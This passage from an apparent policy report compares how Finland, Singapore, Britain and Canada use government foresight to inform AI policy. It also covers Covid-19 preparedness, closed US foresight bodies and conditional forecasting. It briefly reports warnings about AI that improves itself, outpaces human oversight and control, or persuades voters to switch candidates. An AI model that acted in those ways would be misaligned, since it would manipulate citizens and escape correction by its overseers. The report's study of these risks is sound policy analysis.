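2. Petteri Orpo, the prime minister, presented it in a plenary session. The Parliament of Finland (2025) then sent it to the Committee for the Future and gave other committees until 1 March 2026 to comment.
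3. The committee heard nearly sixty people. It asked them first about the quality of the foresight, and then about seven themes of its own choosing, one of which was AI.
4. On 27 May 2026 Parliament adopted a resolution with eight demands on the government.
5. Under Finland's constitution, the government has to tell Parliament every year what it has done about such decisions.

The duty to respond is weaker than it sounds, because a minister can answer a demand with a paragraph about existing programmes. But the duty has changed how the government does foresight. Parliament asked for scenarios in 2019, and according to the minutes of the Parliament of Finland, the speech introducing the 2025 report presented its four scenarios as the answer to that request.

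The new demands vary widely in precision. In the first, the Parliament of Finland's *Valtioneuvoston tulevaisuusselonteon ensimmäinen osa* (2026) tells the government to reverse the order of the two reports it writes each term. The broad scenarios would come out about a year before an election, in time to inform the parties' negotiations over a new government. The second report, on one important theme, would follow early in the term instead of near its end, so that ministers could start on its proposals while still in office. It will be easy to see whether the government complies. The demand on AI, which has no deadline and doesn't name a ministry, is only for better preparation for the changes that AI brings, and for uncertainty and repeated crises in general.

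The process is also slow for a subject like AI. More than eight months passed between the report's publication and the resolution. METR estimates that the length of software tasks AI can complete has doubled every 131 days since 2023. At that rate, it would have grown nearly fourfold between the report and the resolution.

The most useful evidence on the scenarios comes from Parliament's own review, the Committee for the Future's *Valtioneuvoston tulevaisuusselonteon ensimmäinen osa* (2026). The four scenarios are a world of co-operation, one dominated by technology giants, one of rival blocs and one that is falling apart. They draw on a background study of almost 500 pages covering 26 forces of change. Each ministry is responsible for tracking particular forces between reports.

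The experts the committee consulted thought highly of this work, but many found it too general. The government gave the scenarios no probabilities and did not separate near-certain developments from unlikely but severe ones. The experts said this made it harder for decision-makers to set priorities. They also asked who would check which scenario was coming true, and with what measures.

Several ministries told the committee that they had plenty of foresight material but did not systematically connect it to budgets, which still rely mainly on information about the past. They also said that some ministries' leaders do not require officials to use foresight, and that without a strong mandate it easily gives way to other work. Advocates of foresight units have mostly asserted that urgent work crowds out long-range work, and here officials confirm it from experience. But Finland already has a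 central foresight unit, in the Prime Minister's Office, as well as a parliamentary committee, so this evidence supports the advocates' account of the problem better than it supports creating foresight units to solve it.

Parliament's finance committee could have helped with the budget problem, but it was among the nine committees that sent no opinion on the report. (The Committee for the Future had invited sixteen.)

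An outside assessment from 2024 is harsher. The Sustainable Governance Indicators (SGI), a set of expert ratings of governments, give Finland nine out of ten for foresight capacity but describe government planning as rigid and mostly tied to a single expected future. The unit in the Prime Minister's Office offers ministries tools, training and coaching, but its effect on their habits is unclear, and the government had cut a research programme that served the cabinet directly. The rating predates the latest scenarios, and the experts who spoke to the committee in 2025 and 2026 saw considerable improvement. Still, the gap between the score and the text is a reason not to judge a country by its list of institutions.

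The committee asked about AI dangers that a model test would miss. One expert described an economy in 2035 in which AI depends on long chains of cloud services, chips, software and data. If a few suppliers dominate, a fault, an update or a business decision at one of them could disrupt dozens or hundreds of processes in several sectors at once. The expert called this a monoculture risk, and it is similar to the risk in the imaginary office's contracts. The committee also heard about coding agents that improve themselves and chatbots that can persuade voters to switch candidates.

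The committee also asked about young workers. American data showed a 16% fall in early-career employment in occupations exposed to AI, but there was no such effect in Finland or Denmark, perhaps because their companies were slower to adopt AI. The expert still recommended changes to education and new ways of learning on the job, in case AI takes over the routine tasks through which young people have usually learned a profession. Finland's parliament was thus discussing a harm that had not yet appeared in Finnish figures, whereas India's guidelines largely defer action until there is evidence of harm in India. However, nobody at the hearings worked for a company that builds frontier models, and Finland has no equivalent of AISI to tell the committee what unreleased systems can do.

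Sitra gives Finland a source of foresight that ministers do not control. Parliament founded it in 1967 to mark fifty years of independence, and a 1990 law puts it under Parliament's supervision. It funds its work from an endowment of roughly €1 billion, so a government that dislikes its conclusions cannot simply cut off its funding. Its annual report, Sitra (2026), lists shorter studies of the security environment, the economy and young people's loss of faith in the future. One of its four "megatrends" for the next decade is that AI is changing the foundations of society. Sitra's *Artificial intelligence is transforming the foundations of society* is mainly concerned with research, education, decision-making and other institutions that people rely on for knowledge.

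Sitra also consults the public about AI. Reaktor's *Finns want AI in public services to be transparent, European, and human-led* (2026) describes an online discussion that the technology company ran with Sitra in autumn 2025. Nearly 6,500 Finns took part, and the organisers turned the results into a rulebook for language models in public services. Officials can use the results to decide what people want from AI, but can learn little from them about what AI will be able to do. The committee has commissioned more technical work, including a study in *Societal transformations 2026* for which Björkroth, Linturi and colleagues (2026) used AI to help identify a hundred radical technologies and consider their effects up to 2045.

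### Singapore

Singapore's foresight began in its Ministry of Defence, which used scenarios in the 1980s and opened an office for them in 1991. In 1995 the government moved that office to the Prime Minister's Office. In 2004 the National Security Coordination Secretariat started the Risk Assessment and Horizon Scanning programme to search for early signs of threats. The Centre for Strategic Futures followed in 2010. It runs and co-ordinates foresight across the government, and since 2015 it has belonged to the strategy group in the Prime Minister's Office. The government set up these bodies by executive decision rather than through a foresight law.

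Singapore's system addresses two weaknesses that Finnish ministries complain about. In 2010 Singapore set up a unit in the Ministry of Finance to build futures work into budgeting, and it put the head of the civil service in charge of a foresight network for senior policymakers. Foresight skills also help officials win promotion, which gives them a personal reason to take part. The School of International Futures gives Singapore five out of five for impact but calls the same impact "medium/high", so the scores are rough. Its account dates from 2021 and does not cover what the Centre has done about AI since.

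Singapore's AI policy has developed mostly in other offices. The country has no general AI law, and Lim's *Assurance as Infrastructure* describes three layers of policy. The first is existing law on matters such as data protection and online safety, which regulators enforce. In July 2025, for example, the financial regulator fined nine institutions a total of S$27.45 million. The second is narrow new laws, which Parliament passes when existing ones leave an urgent gap. In late 2024, Parliament took about five weeks to ban deepfakes of candidates in election advertising.

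Testing and voluntary guidance make up the third layer. AI Verify, a government-developed toolkit, lets companies check their systems against 11 principles, such as transparency and reproducibility. Another scheme pairs specialist testers with firms that already use AI. The guidance is mostly optional, but Lim expects parts of it to become requirements in practice as customers and insurers start to ask for them. A national AI safety institute, which the government placed at Nanyang Technological University in May 2024, works on better tests.

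Foresight should be most likely to inform AI policy in Singapore, which has well-placed foresight teams and a small, well-organised civil service. Good evidence would be a rule or test that cites an earlier scenario or warning from the Centre for Strategic Futures. Lim's account contains no such example. Neither does *Governing AI* (2025), although it would have been a natural place for one, since it explains to public officers how the country governs AI and appeared in ETHOS, the civil service's own journal. The article asks officers to report new concerns to the digital ministry and its media and technology authority, and names an AI Governance Roundtable as a place to do so, but it does not mention the Centre or the risk-scanning programme.

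The absence of a published link between Singapore's foresight work and its AI policy is only weak evidence that no link exists. Officials who trained in scenario planning may use it without saying so, and the security secretariat is unlikely to publish its warnings. But outsiders cannot tell whether there is a confidential link or none, so Singapore's example cannot prove that a strong foresight tradition leads to better AI policy.

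The AI policy may also need less foresight than most. The ETHOS article says that Singapore cannot "anticipate every risk out there" and will keep revising its rules instead. A parliament that can close a gap in five weeks can afford to wait longer before acting, which is close to Collingridge's advice to prefer decisions that a society can quickly correct. (A single party has governed Singapore since independence and holds a large majority, which makes quick laws easier.)

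That approach works for harms that appear gradually and involve someone within a regulator's reach. Lim admits that it works badly for a fault in a foreign model that many organisations use, or for an AI-enabled cyberattack from abroad, where there may be no Singaporean company responsible. Five weeks would also be far too long during an attack. The national risk-scanning programme could contribute most in these cases. It could publish a short annual summary of the AI risks it has passed to regulators, leaving out the sensitive parts, so that the public could see whether it is contributing there.

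### The United Kingdom

Britain's national foresight programme began in 1994 and is now part of the Government Office for Science, led by the government's chief scientific adviser, Angela McLean. She wants the 2026 AI scenarios to be a shared starting point for every department. According to the office, departments used the first set of scenarios to test their policies and often ask for help with it. But no law requires the office to keep the scenarios up to date, or a department to explain why it has ignored them.

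AISI is much closer to decision-makers. In July, the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) announced that responsibility for AISI would move from the science and technology department to a new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet. The same office contains the AI Taskforce, which directs and implements the government's AI strategy and promotes the use of AI in public services. AISI's testers would therefore work close to the prime minister, but also to colleagues whose success depends on AI adoption, and they will need protection from pressure to play down bad results.

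The move does not bring the scenario team any closer, but the team may have an ally in Patrick Vallance, who chairs the Taskforce and reports directly to the prime minister. He ran the Government Office for Science as chief scientific adviser from 2018 to 2023. A personal connection like this can work very well, but it depends on the person staying in the post.

In late November AISI's access led to an unusually direct warning about the growing risks from AI, which its directors sent to the prime minister in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026; quoted in The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). AISI thinks AI that improves itself without human involvement has come much closer in recent months. It believes, though it remains "highly uncertain", that capabilities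 could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. It has no reliable evidence that today's safety techniques will be adequate for much stronger systems.

On 30 November Burnham read part of the letter to a committee of MPs. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), published by the Prime Minister's Office that day, announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which Burnham will chair. He had also spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind that weekend, so it is unclear how much the letter contributed to the decision.

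Few foresight teams get a warning to a head of government so quickly. But the letter's central claim has a weakness as foresight, because it gives no date or probability. If AI has not escaped human control by 2030, AISI can still say it claimed only that this "could" happen. AISI's staff could add narrower forecasts, such as the probability that a leading developer will report by the end of 2027 that AI does most of the developer's research without human direction.

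The British government has been able to collect such forecasts since 2020, when its intelligence analysts launched an internal website called Cosmic Bazaar. More than a thousand officials from many departments have used it to estimate the probability of future events, and they receive scores for accuracy. Its best-known questions concern geopolitics. Because the site is internal, outsiders cannot check how well its users predict AI developments or whether ministers see the results. Publishing a few dozen AI questions a year, with the scores, would cost little and would reveal no secrets if officials chose the questions carefully.

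The new Cabinet committee could connect these separate pieces of work. Cabinet committees can make decisions that bind the whole government, which no foresight body in the four countries can do. The committee's remit is to pursue the opportunities of AI as well as manage the dangers. The announcement does not say whether it will regularly receive scenarios or forecasts, or have to respond to them. The government has also promised another £500 million for testing frontier AI, for AI-powered cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. £1 million of that, or 0.2%, would pay for perhaps ten analysts for a year.

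A prime minister can abolish a Cabinet committee as easily as create one. Burnham took office in July, and a successor may care less about AI. For the arrangement to outlast him, the government would need a duty that Parliament can enforce, such as making a yearly statement on how it has responded to AISI's warnings and the AI scenarios.

### Canada

Policy Horizons Canada has survived several changes of government. It began in 1996 as a research secretariat in the Privy Council Office, the department that supports the prime minister and the cabinet, and became a foresight centre around 2010. It is now part of the federal employment department. It studies emerging issues, discusses them with officials and trains civil servants. In two projects linked to Canada's 150th anniversary, it and its predecessor taught foresight to 230 young officials, some of whom may now be senior enough to commission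 foresight studies.

Other Canadian foresight teams have been closed or interrupted. The health department opened a unit in 2006 and closed it in 2009, and the foreign ministry's foresight work stopped for a time and resumed only in 2015. Policy Horizons has a protection that a team inside one department usually lacks: a steering committee of deputy ministers, the top civil servants in their departments, who stay when ministers leave. The Privy Council Office has a seat on the committee, and the School of International Futures found that its support was crucial to making foresight part of ordinary policymaking.

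Policy Horizons judges its influence by these officials' feedback and by how many requests it receives. Those are reasonable signs that people find its work useful, but a department may value a workshop and request another without changing its plans.

In 2024, Policy Horizons Canada used a survey of several hundred people to rank 35 possible disruptions by likelihood and impact. One of the ten most serious was that AI "runs wild". The ranking helps officials set priorities, but that forecast is too loosely worded for anyone to score its accuracy. The British scenario team has deliberately avoided estimating likelihood and impact.

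Canada opened its AI Safety Institute in November 2024, with C$50 million over five years. It belongs to the industry department and funds research on the risks of advanced models. The institute and Policy Horizons do not appear to have a formal relationship, which is a missed opportunity. Researchers at the institute could define "AI runs wild" precisely enough to test for it, while Policy Horizons, which is part of the employment department, is well placed to study what happens to workers if a model passes every safety test. Canada could easily follow the British approach, in which AISI helped to write the government's scenarios, without creating a new organisation.

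### Six functions of foresight

The OECD sorts foresight bodies by what they do for a government. It distinguishes six functions and illustrates them with bodies from several countries, including some from Finland, Britain and Canada. It does not classify the British and Canadian central teams or anything in Singapore, but their work makes it fairly clear where they belong:

| Function | Finland | Singapore | United Kingdom | Canada |
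|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent advice and methods for many policy areas | Sitra, Government Foresight Group | — | — | — |
| Shaping the government's agenda | — | — | — | Advisory Council on AI |
| Adviser or minister for one long-term agenda | — | — | Future Generations Commissioner in Wales | — |
| Projects across ministries | Ministries' joint scenarios | Strategic Futures Network | Defence ministry's futures team | Federal Foresight Network |
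| Central analysis of major trends | Prime Minister's Office unit | Centre for Strategic Futures | Government Office for Science | Policy Horizons Canada |
| Council or committee that advises politicians | Committee for the Future | — | — | — |

All four countries have a central team and some way of working across ministries. Finland differs mainly in also having a fund that ministers cannot easily silence and a committee of politicians who have to read the work and reply to it.

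The typology is less helpful for AI. The only body in it that specialises in AI is Canada's Advisory Council on Artificial Intelligence, created in 2019, and the OECD acknowledges that foresight is not the council's main purpose. The council has had two working groups, one on public trust and one on turning Canadian inventions into profitable products, so it has been at least as concerned with growth as with risk. None of the six functions covers testing bodies such as AISI, although AISI has recently had more direct access to a head of government than most of the bodies in the typology.

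According to the OECD, Finnish experience also suggests that foresight works best inside existing structures, and that a central organisation that controls it too tightly becomes slow and loses touch with ministries' daily work. This counts against an isolated AI foresight unit, but not against a small central team that co-ordinates people elsewhere, which is how Finland works.

### What other countries could copy

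Several countries have borrowed from Finland. Lithuania's parliament has its own Committee for the Future, and parliamentary committees of this kind have met at three international summits since 2022. Estonia's parliament has had a Foresight Centre since 2017, backed by a law and an expert council. After some years, the centre compares its old scenarios with what happened, which the Finnish system does not do.

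Estonia copied Finland's foresight institutions, but its politics remained different. SGI reports that the centre has only an implicit connection to the government and that foresight still lags, partly because successive governments have struggled to agree even on short-term goals. Finnish parties can use a scenario report in coalition negotiations because they expect to negotiate a detailed programme. In a country where cabinets fall every year, no government would be in a position to use such a report.

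New Zealand has a cheaper model that needs no central unit. A 2020 law requires the head of each government department to publish a briefing on long-term trends, risks and opportunities at least once every three years, independently of ministers. Because this legal duty falls on officials, a minister cannot cancel an unwelcome briefing. But the law does not define "long-term", and three years between briefings is too long for AI. A country that borrowed the idea could ask for a few pages on AI every year and the full briefing less often.

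Rules like these are the easiest things to copy because they require few new staff. A government could make each ministry responsible for tracking particular changes, as in Finland, and have the AI testing body help write its scenarios, as in Britain. It could also check old scenarios, as in Estonia. The most important rule is the duty to reply. A parliament that wants one should make its AI demands as precise as the Finnish demand about timing. For example, it could ask the government to explain by June how public services would continue if their largest AI supplier withdrew, which is much harder to evade than a request for better preparation.

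Funding and political conditions are harder to copy. Few parliaments will give a foresight fund a billion euros, and a government that expects to lose the next election has little reason to create an independent body that would criticize it. Singapore's system owes much to one senior official who promoted foresight in every post he held, and to a ruling party that could expect to still be in office when the long-term benefits arrived.

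Elsewhere, foresight bodies and plans have often been short-lived, sometimes because the government changed. New Zealand set up a Commission for the Future under a 1977 law and disbanded it in 1982. Sweden's committee on technological innovation and ethics lasted from 2018 until a change of government in 2022. In 2017, Malaysia's prime minister launched a plan for 2050, with wide public participation, and a new government dropped it the next year.

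In Malaysia, a study by the national Academy of Sciences survived the change of government. It looked at what the country might be like in 2050 and was published in the same year as the prime minister's plan. The new government kept using it, and it became the basis of the national science and technology policy for 2021 to 2030. The two projects covered many of the same subjects, but only the plan bore the name of the defeated prime minister's programme. A country with bitterly divided parties might therefore do better to put its AI foresight in a scientific academy or a parliamentary office than beside the prime minister, although that body would have to work harder to get the government's attention.

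## Whether foresight changes government decisions

Malaysia's science academy saw its study of 2050 become the basis of national policy, but few foresight bodies can point to a decision they changed. Most of the work between a warning and a decision falls to people outside the foresight team. Suppose an analyst in the imaginary AI office fears that two foreign companies will soon run most of the country's public services. The warning could come to nothing for five reasons:

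1. Nobody notices the problem, because the contracts sit in separate ministries and no one adds them up.
2. Nobody believes the warning, because neither company has ever cut off a customer.
3. Nobody is responsible. Every ministry agrees that there is a problem and assumes that another ministry will deal with it.
4. There is no money for a second supplier, which would cost an extra £20 million.
5. There is no political reward. The minister would have to pay now, and if the precaution works, voters will never notice.

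A team of analysts can deal with the first obstacle and help with the second. If a warning has a 70% chance of getting past each of the five obstacles, independently of the others, it leads to action 17% of the time. Perfect detection would raise that only to 24%. The numbers are invented, but they show how a government could hire excellent analysts and get little benefit from them.

There is some evidence for the last obstacle. The political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found in 2009 that American voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not on disaster preparation. They estimated that each dollar spent on preparation prevented about fifteen dollars of later damage.

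### Evaluations of foresight

The School of International Futures looked for effects of foresight on policy in its 2021 comparison of eight countries. Its researchers reviewed the literature, held interviews and ran a workshop for more than thirty experienced practitioners. The interviewees valued foresight, but the researchers found it hard to connect specific foresight work to specific policy changes, partly because the effects come much later.

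The study could not have settled whether foresight changes government decisions, because the researchers chose the eight countries partly for how active and influential their foresight already seemed, and included none without foresight for comparison. Most of what they heard came from people who work in foresight, and the School itself advises governments on it.

The School's examples are weak evidence of foresight's effects. It mentions that Singapore recovered from the global financial crisis faster than other countries, but Singapore also had large reserves and an economy that recovers quickly when world trade does. In the United Arab Emirates, a foresight team let people smell the air of a smoggy future through a mask. This reportedly had a significant effect on climate policy, but nobody knows what officials would have decided without it. The School also cites research linking companies'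 foresight to their later growth, but good management may explain both.

A government could test this better by randomly assigning half of the policy plans awaiting approval to a scenario workshop, then counting how many plans officials changed in each half. If officials normally changed 20% of plans and the workshops raised that to 40%, about 80 plans in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference. Someone would still have to judge whether the changes were improvements, preferably without knowing which plans had gone through a workshop.

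Prevented harm is harder to count, because nobody can observe the disaster that would otherwise have happened. Before 2000, governments and companies spent huge sums repairing computers that might have misread the date. Few computers failed, and people still disagree about whether the repairs prevented a crisis or mostly wasted money. An evaluator who counts only visible successes will favour people who respond to disasters over those who prevent them.

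### What Britain knew before Covid-19

The Covid-19 pandemic is the best available test, because governments had received warnings and written plans beforehand, and could then see how good both were. *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024) examined Britain's preparations. Heather Hallett, a former judge, chairs the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, which can compel people to testify and hand over documents. This gives her stronger evidence than a few dozen voluntary interviews would, although hindsight makes it easier to pick out the warnings that came true.

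From 2005, the British government's risk assessments ranked pandemic influenza as the most serious civil emergency facing the country. Scientists had also warned about coronaviruses, the family of viruses behind the SARS outbreak of 2002–03 and the later outbreaks of MERS. In 2018 the World Health Organization's list of research priorities included SARS and MERS, along with "Disease X", an unknown infection that might cause the next pandemic. Officials also knew that their plans were weak. In October 2016 more than 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day simulation of a flu pandemic, and the organisers concluded that Britain could not cope with a severe one.

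Britain's 2019 risk assessment misjudged the threat from new infectious diseases other than flu. Its worst case was 820,000 deaths for flu and 200 for any other new infectious disease, with no scenario in between. Covid-19 killed more than 225,000 people in Britain by June 2023. The figure of 200 came from data on SARS. In 2013 the government's expert committee had called such an outbreak likely, but warned that nobody could yet estimate its probability or impact any further. The health department used the SARS figures anyway, and so presented a deeply uncertain risk as a small one.

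Officials also assumed that a pandemic would spread whatever they did. Mark Walport, then the government's chief scientific adviser, urged the prime minister in 2013 to use the risk assessment to prevent emergencies as well as handle them. He repeated the advice twice in 2014, and told the Inquiry that he had begun to sound like "a broken record".

Exercise Alice, held in February 2016, simulated a MERS outbreak and produced a list of twelve actions. The health department did not assign them to anyone. Two that it never completed were a briefing on how South Korea had handled MERS and a comparison of quarantine with voluntary isolation.

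The lessons of Cygnus got further. In February 2017 Theresa May, the prime minister, attended a meeting of the ministerial committee on such threats. The committee asked for more varied scenarios and more radical ways to slow transmission, but never met again. Officials set up a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board and left both requests out of its work plan. The board then went a year without meeting while officials prepared for Britain to leave the European Union without a deal. In June 2020 work on 14 of the exercise's 22 lessons was still incomplete. Hallett notes that the board was going to miss its deadline even without Brexit. Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in 2018, testified that the board's existence had reassured him.

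### What a foresight unit would have changed

A foresight unit might have corrected the misjudgement, though it would have added little to what officials had already foreseen. The government's advisers on respiratory viruses mostly answered questions from the health department, and one of them, the virologist Wendy Barclay, told the Inquiry that these tasks left no time to consider the unexpected. The head of the team that produced the risk assessments said the team lacked the capacity to work on several pandemic scenarios. A few analysts who set their own agenda could have asked what would happen if a coronavirus spread as easily as flu.

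The unit might also have made the same mistake as everyone else. Many witnesses blamed that mistake on groupthink, and the unit would probably have recruited from the same circle of experts. Its scenario would have mattered only if the health department had used it to plan for mass testing. Hallett herself accepts that nobody could reasonably expect Britain to have been fully prepared for an unknown disease on this scale.

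A foresight unit would have been least able to help with the unfinished work. Cygnus had already produced a clear warning, and ministers had agreed on some of the next steps, but the government lacked someone with the authority to make departments finish the work. An independent auditor who published a list of overdue tasks every six months could have helped more than another scenario. This supports the part of Policy Exchange's plan that would audit how prepared the government is for AI.

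Countries that had suffered earlier outbreaks did better against Covid-19. South Korea had expanded its laboratory network and isolation facilities after its MERS outbreak in 2015, and Taiwan, after its experience of SARS, could also expand testing quickly. Britain had only one confirmed case of SARS, and the mild swine flu of 2009 gave its governments a false sense of security. Experience seems to have persuaded governments where warnings had not. For AI, this makes other countries' accidents especially valuable as lessons, provided that governments are briefed on them.

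### How two American foresight bodies closed

Good analysts also need a lasting institution to work for. The US Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to study the likely effects of new technologies. The office produced about 750 studies under a board with equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats. By the 1990s it cost about $22 million a year, a tiny part of Congress's budget. In 1995 the new Republican majority, which had promised to shrink government and wanted to start with Congress, stopped funding the office.

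Critics had complained that the office duplicated other agencies' work and that its studies often took more than a year, so some came too late for the votes they were meant to inform. These were reasons to reform the office, but closing it was an easy way to save money because few voters had heard of it. Congress never repealed the law that created the office, and could revive it by funding it again. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, has taken over some of the work and opened a small foresight centre in 2018.

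In the other case, which is more recent and more political, Tulsi Gabbard's Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) abolished the team behind the *Global Trends* reports in 2025 and scrapped the edition the team had just drafted. The National Intelligence Council had published the series since 1997. *How Tulsi Gabbard Is Censoring the Future*, a column by former intelligence officer Paul Pillar, credits earlier editions with raising the possibility of a global pandemic.

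In ODNI's *Fact Sheet*, Gabbard's staff explained the closure by accusing the team of neglecting its purpose, breaking professional standards and pushing partisan views that conflicted with every one of the president's national security priorities. The first two charges could justify closing a foresight team, but outsiders cannot check them without the draft. The third is a poor reason, because a team that may describe only futures consistent with the president's priorities cannot warn him that those priorities are mistaken. Saving money does not seem to have been the main motive, since ODNI lists savings from four other cuts but none from this one.

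Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, denied that the Global Trends reports had ever followed a political agenda. According to Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent*, former officials thought the real problem was the draft's treatment of climate change. The work will also be hard to restart, because the team used to spend months preparing each edition under the outgoing administration. A new president who wanted a report would first have to hire people to write it.

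The council survived, and ODNI (2026) published its latest annual threat assessment in March 2026, but the government cut the part that looked furthest ahead. Gabbard also told the intelligence agencies' research arm, which had funded the contests that first identified superforecasters, to concentrate on near-term problems.

### Forecasts that depend on a decision

Sarma and colleagues argue that decision-makers have neglected forecasts partly because forecasts seldom show how a decision would change the outcome. A minister who is told that an event has a 20% chance of happening can't tell from that alone whether a proposed policy would lower the chance to 10% or leave it unchanged.

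On his first day as health secretary, for example, Hancock received a note in which officials put the chance of a flu pandemic at 3% a year and the deaths in a reasonable worst case at 750,000. They mentioned contingency plans but did not estimate how many of those deaths more testing or more hospital beds would prevent. The worst case could not have helped with this, because it left out the effect of any countermeasures.

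Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional forecasts, which give a separate probability for each course of action. Suppose forecasters see a 20% chance that a fault at an AI supplier will stop a country's benefit payments for more than a week by the end of 2029, at a cost of £500 million. With invented figures, a conditional version might look like this:

| Decision | Chance of a stoppage | Expected loss | Cost of the measure | Total |
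|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 20% | £100 million | — | £100 million |
| Write an emergency plan | 18% | £90 million | £2 million | £92 million |
| Add a second supplier | 8% | £40 million | £20 million | £60 million |

The first row alone would have given the minister a reason to worry, but not to choose the second supplier over the cheaper emergency plan.

Conditional forecasts are easy to misread because a government's decision reveals information about the conditions it faces. Suppose the chance of a stoppage is 10% in quiet times and 40% in troubled times, and a second supplier halves it in both. If the ministry would add a supplier only in troubled times, an accurate forecaster will give a 20% chance of a stoppage if it adds one and 10% if it doesn't. The second supplier then appears to double the risk. Organisers can avoid this by asking forecasters to imagine that the ministry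 decides at random.

Conditional forecasts are slower to score too, because once the minister has chosen, only the forecast for that choice can be compared with events. A unit would need many decisions to show that its forecasts were any good. Sarma and colleagues also doubt that such planning will develop by itself, and expect that senior officials will have to require it.

### Comparing the remedies

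Reformers mostly propose four ways to get foresight into decisions, and each helps at a different point:

| Remedy | What it helps with | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| A duty to respond | Making someone responsible | The minister replies but does nothing |
| A place near the head of government | Getting a warning heard and believed | Attention moves to the next crisis |
| Protected funding | Keeping the team alive | Nobody has to read its work |
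| Officials taking part | Making the warning credible | Participants lack the money or power to act |

Before Covid-19, officials from thirteen British government departments took part in Cygnus, a pandemic flu exercise, and the prime minister discussed pandemic flu with colleagues four months later. This led the government to start preparations, but it did not finish them. The people who would have had to act also knew too little. Only eight of the 42 local emergency planning groups took part in the exercise, and the Local Government Association, whose members are responsible for social care, obtained the report only in 2020, after another organisation had gone to court.

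Hallett therefore wants governments to publish the findings of every exercise within three months, and within six months a plan that names who will do what. The public could then see whether governments had acted, a scrutiny that officials did not have to fear after Cygnus. One case cannot prove that publication would have worked, but publishing takes little effort and addresses the stage at which the warning was lost.

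A duty to respond needs someone to enforce it. Finland's parliament can at least ask its government each year what it has done. In 1974 the US House of Representatives told nearly all its standing committees to make forecasts in their own fields. But some of the School of International Futures' interviewees said very few do, because nobody holds them to account.

A deadline can get a government to answer recommendations without getting it to accept them all, as happened with the Inquiry's own. In the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *About this module*, Hallett explains that she gave Britain's governments six months to respond. Ministers in London replied on time, in January 2025, but declined to create an independent statutory body for emergency preparedness. Hallett had called this the most important of her ten recommendations, as Markson (2025) notes in *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation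 from first Covid Inquiry report*.

Hallett pressed further in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Letter from the Chair to the Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster* (2025), asking for more detail on how the Cabinet Office would lead preparations across departments. That July the UK government (2025) described its alternative to an independent body. From April 2026, panels with chairs from outside government would examine the most serious risks in turn, and ministers would publish the panels' conclusions and report what they had done in response. This is close to a duty to respond, although no law requires a future government to continue the arrangement.

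Britain has done more to prepare for pandemics since Covid-19 than it did after the earlier warnings. The UK government's *£1 billion invested in health protection as new Pandemic Strategy published* announced far more money than Exercise Cygnus led to, and the new strategy replaced one from 2011. But the government is still slow to publish what it learns from exercises. It held another large pandemic exercise in autumn 2025, and its *Pandemic preparedness strategy* promises the full report only for winter 2026, at least a year later, although Hallett had asked for publication within three months.

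### Closeness to power and independence

The remedies also conflict with each other. The School of International Futures recommends a central unit in or near the heart of government, and it also found that successful units value their independence. It does not explain how to have both. Analysts who work closely with a prime minister learn which decisions are coming and can give advice before they are made. But they also depend on the prime minister for their jobs, so they may start to leave out unwelcome advice.

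At the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, British scientists disagreed about whether government advisers should raise matters that nobody has asked them about. Jonathan Van-Tam, a former deputy chief medical officer, thought that an advisory committee should keep to the questions it receives. Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer for England, thought that advisers should spend about 80% of their time on those questions and 20% on other matters, because otherwise they become an extension of the government. Whitty's rule is better suited to foresight, since nobody in government had asked about a coronavirus pandemic. But busy advisers could easily end up spending all their time on the government's questions, so someone would have to protect the 20%.

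Distance from the president or prime minister does not guarantee a foresight office's survival either. The Office of Technology Assessment answered to Congress and had a bipartisan board, but it still closed when the majority changed. The *Global Trends* team worked inside the intelligence director's own office, and the director ended it with a single decision.

A government can reduce the conflict by having one body warn ministers and another check how they respond. AISI's staff will soon work in the prime minister's office, so they are well placed to deliver a warning about AI quickly, but not to complain in public if the prime minister ignores it. The National Audit Office, which reports to Parliament, could check each year which of AISI's warnings ministers had answered and what they had done about them, without making its own forecasts.

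## Whether countries can rely on shared international assessments

Most countries have no equivalent of AISI to warn their ministers and no frontier AI company they could order to hand over information. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) reports that even many advanced economies lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. Money is part of the reason. CAISI's budget of up to $10 million comes to about three cents per American, but an agency of the same size would cost about $36 a year per person in Barbados, which has about 280,000 people. A small country therefore has to decide whether to build its own foresight unit or use what others publish.

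### Who writes the shared assessments

Governments asked for the International AI Safety Report at Britain's 2023 summit. The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), describes how it was produced. More than thirty writers, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, summarised published research on general-purpose AI. Outside specialists commented on early drafts. Nominees of more than thirty countries and international organisations then reviewed a full draft, as did AI companies and civil society groups. The writers had the final say and made no policy recommendations.

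The UN panel is newer and covers more subjects. The General Assembly created it in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members to three-year terms the following February. They first met in March, held more than sixty online meetings, and published a preliminary report on 1 July that covers education, human rights and the economy as well as security. The first comprehensive report is due in 2027 (United Nations, 2026). The members, who may inform policy but not prescribe it, will report every year and issue short "thematic briefs" in between.

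The OECD does more explicit foresight. In August 2023 it began a survey about 131 possible benefits, risks and solutions. OECD staff planned to turn the results into scenarios, according to the *Expert Group on AI Futures Meeting 2 Summary* (2024). In February 2026 the OECD published four possible futures for 2030, ranging from stalled progress to AI that broadly surpasses people. It breaks each future down into nine kinds of ability, including language, vision and physical manipulation. A country that depends on tourism could therefore consider separately how well robots might clean hotel rooms and how well chatbots might take bookings.

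These three sources are less independent than they look. Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel, and two of its other members were senior advisers to the Safety Report. The Safety Report uses the OECD's scenarios, and the UN panel cites the Safety Report. A warning that appears in all three probably rests on the same evidence.

### Published evidence and future risks

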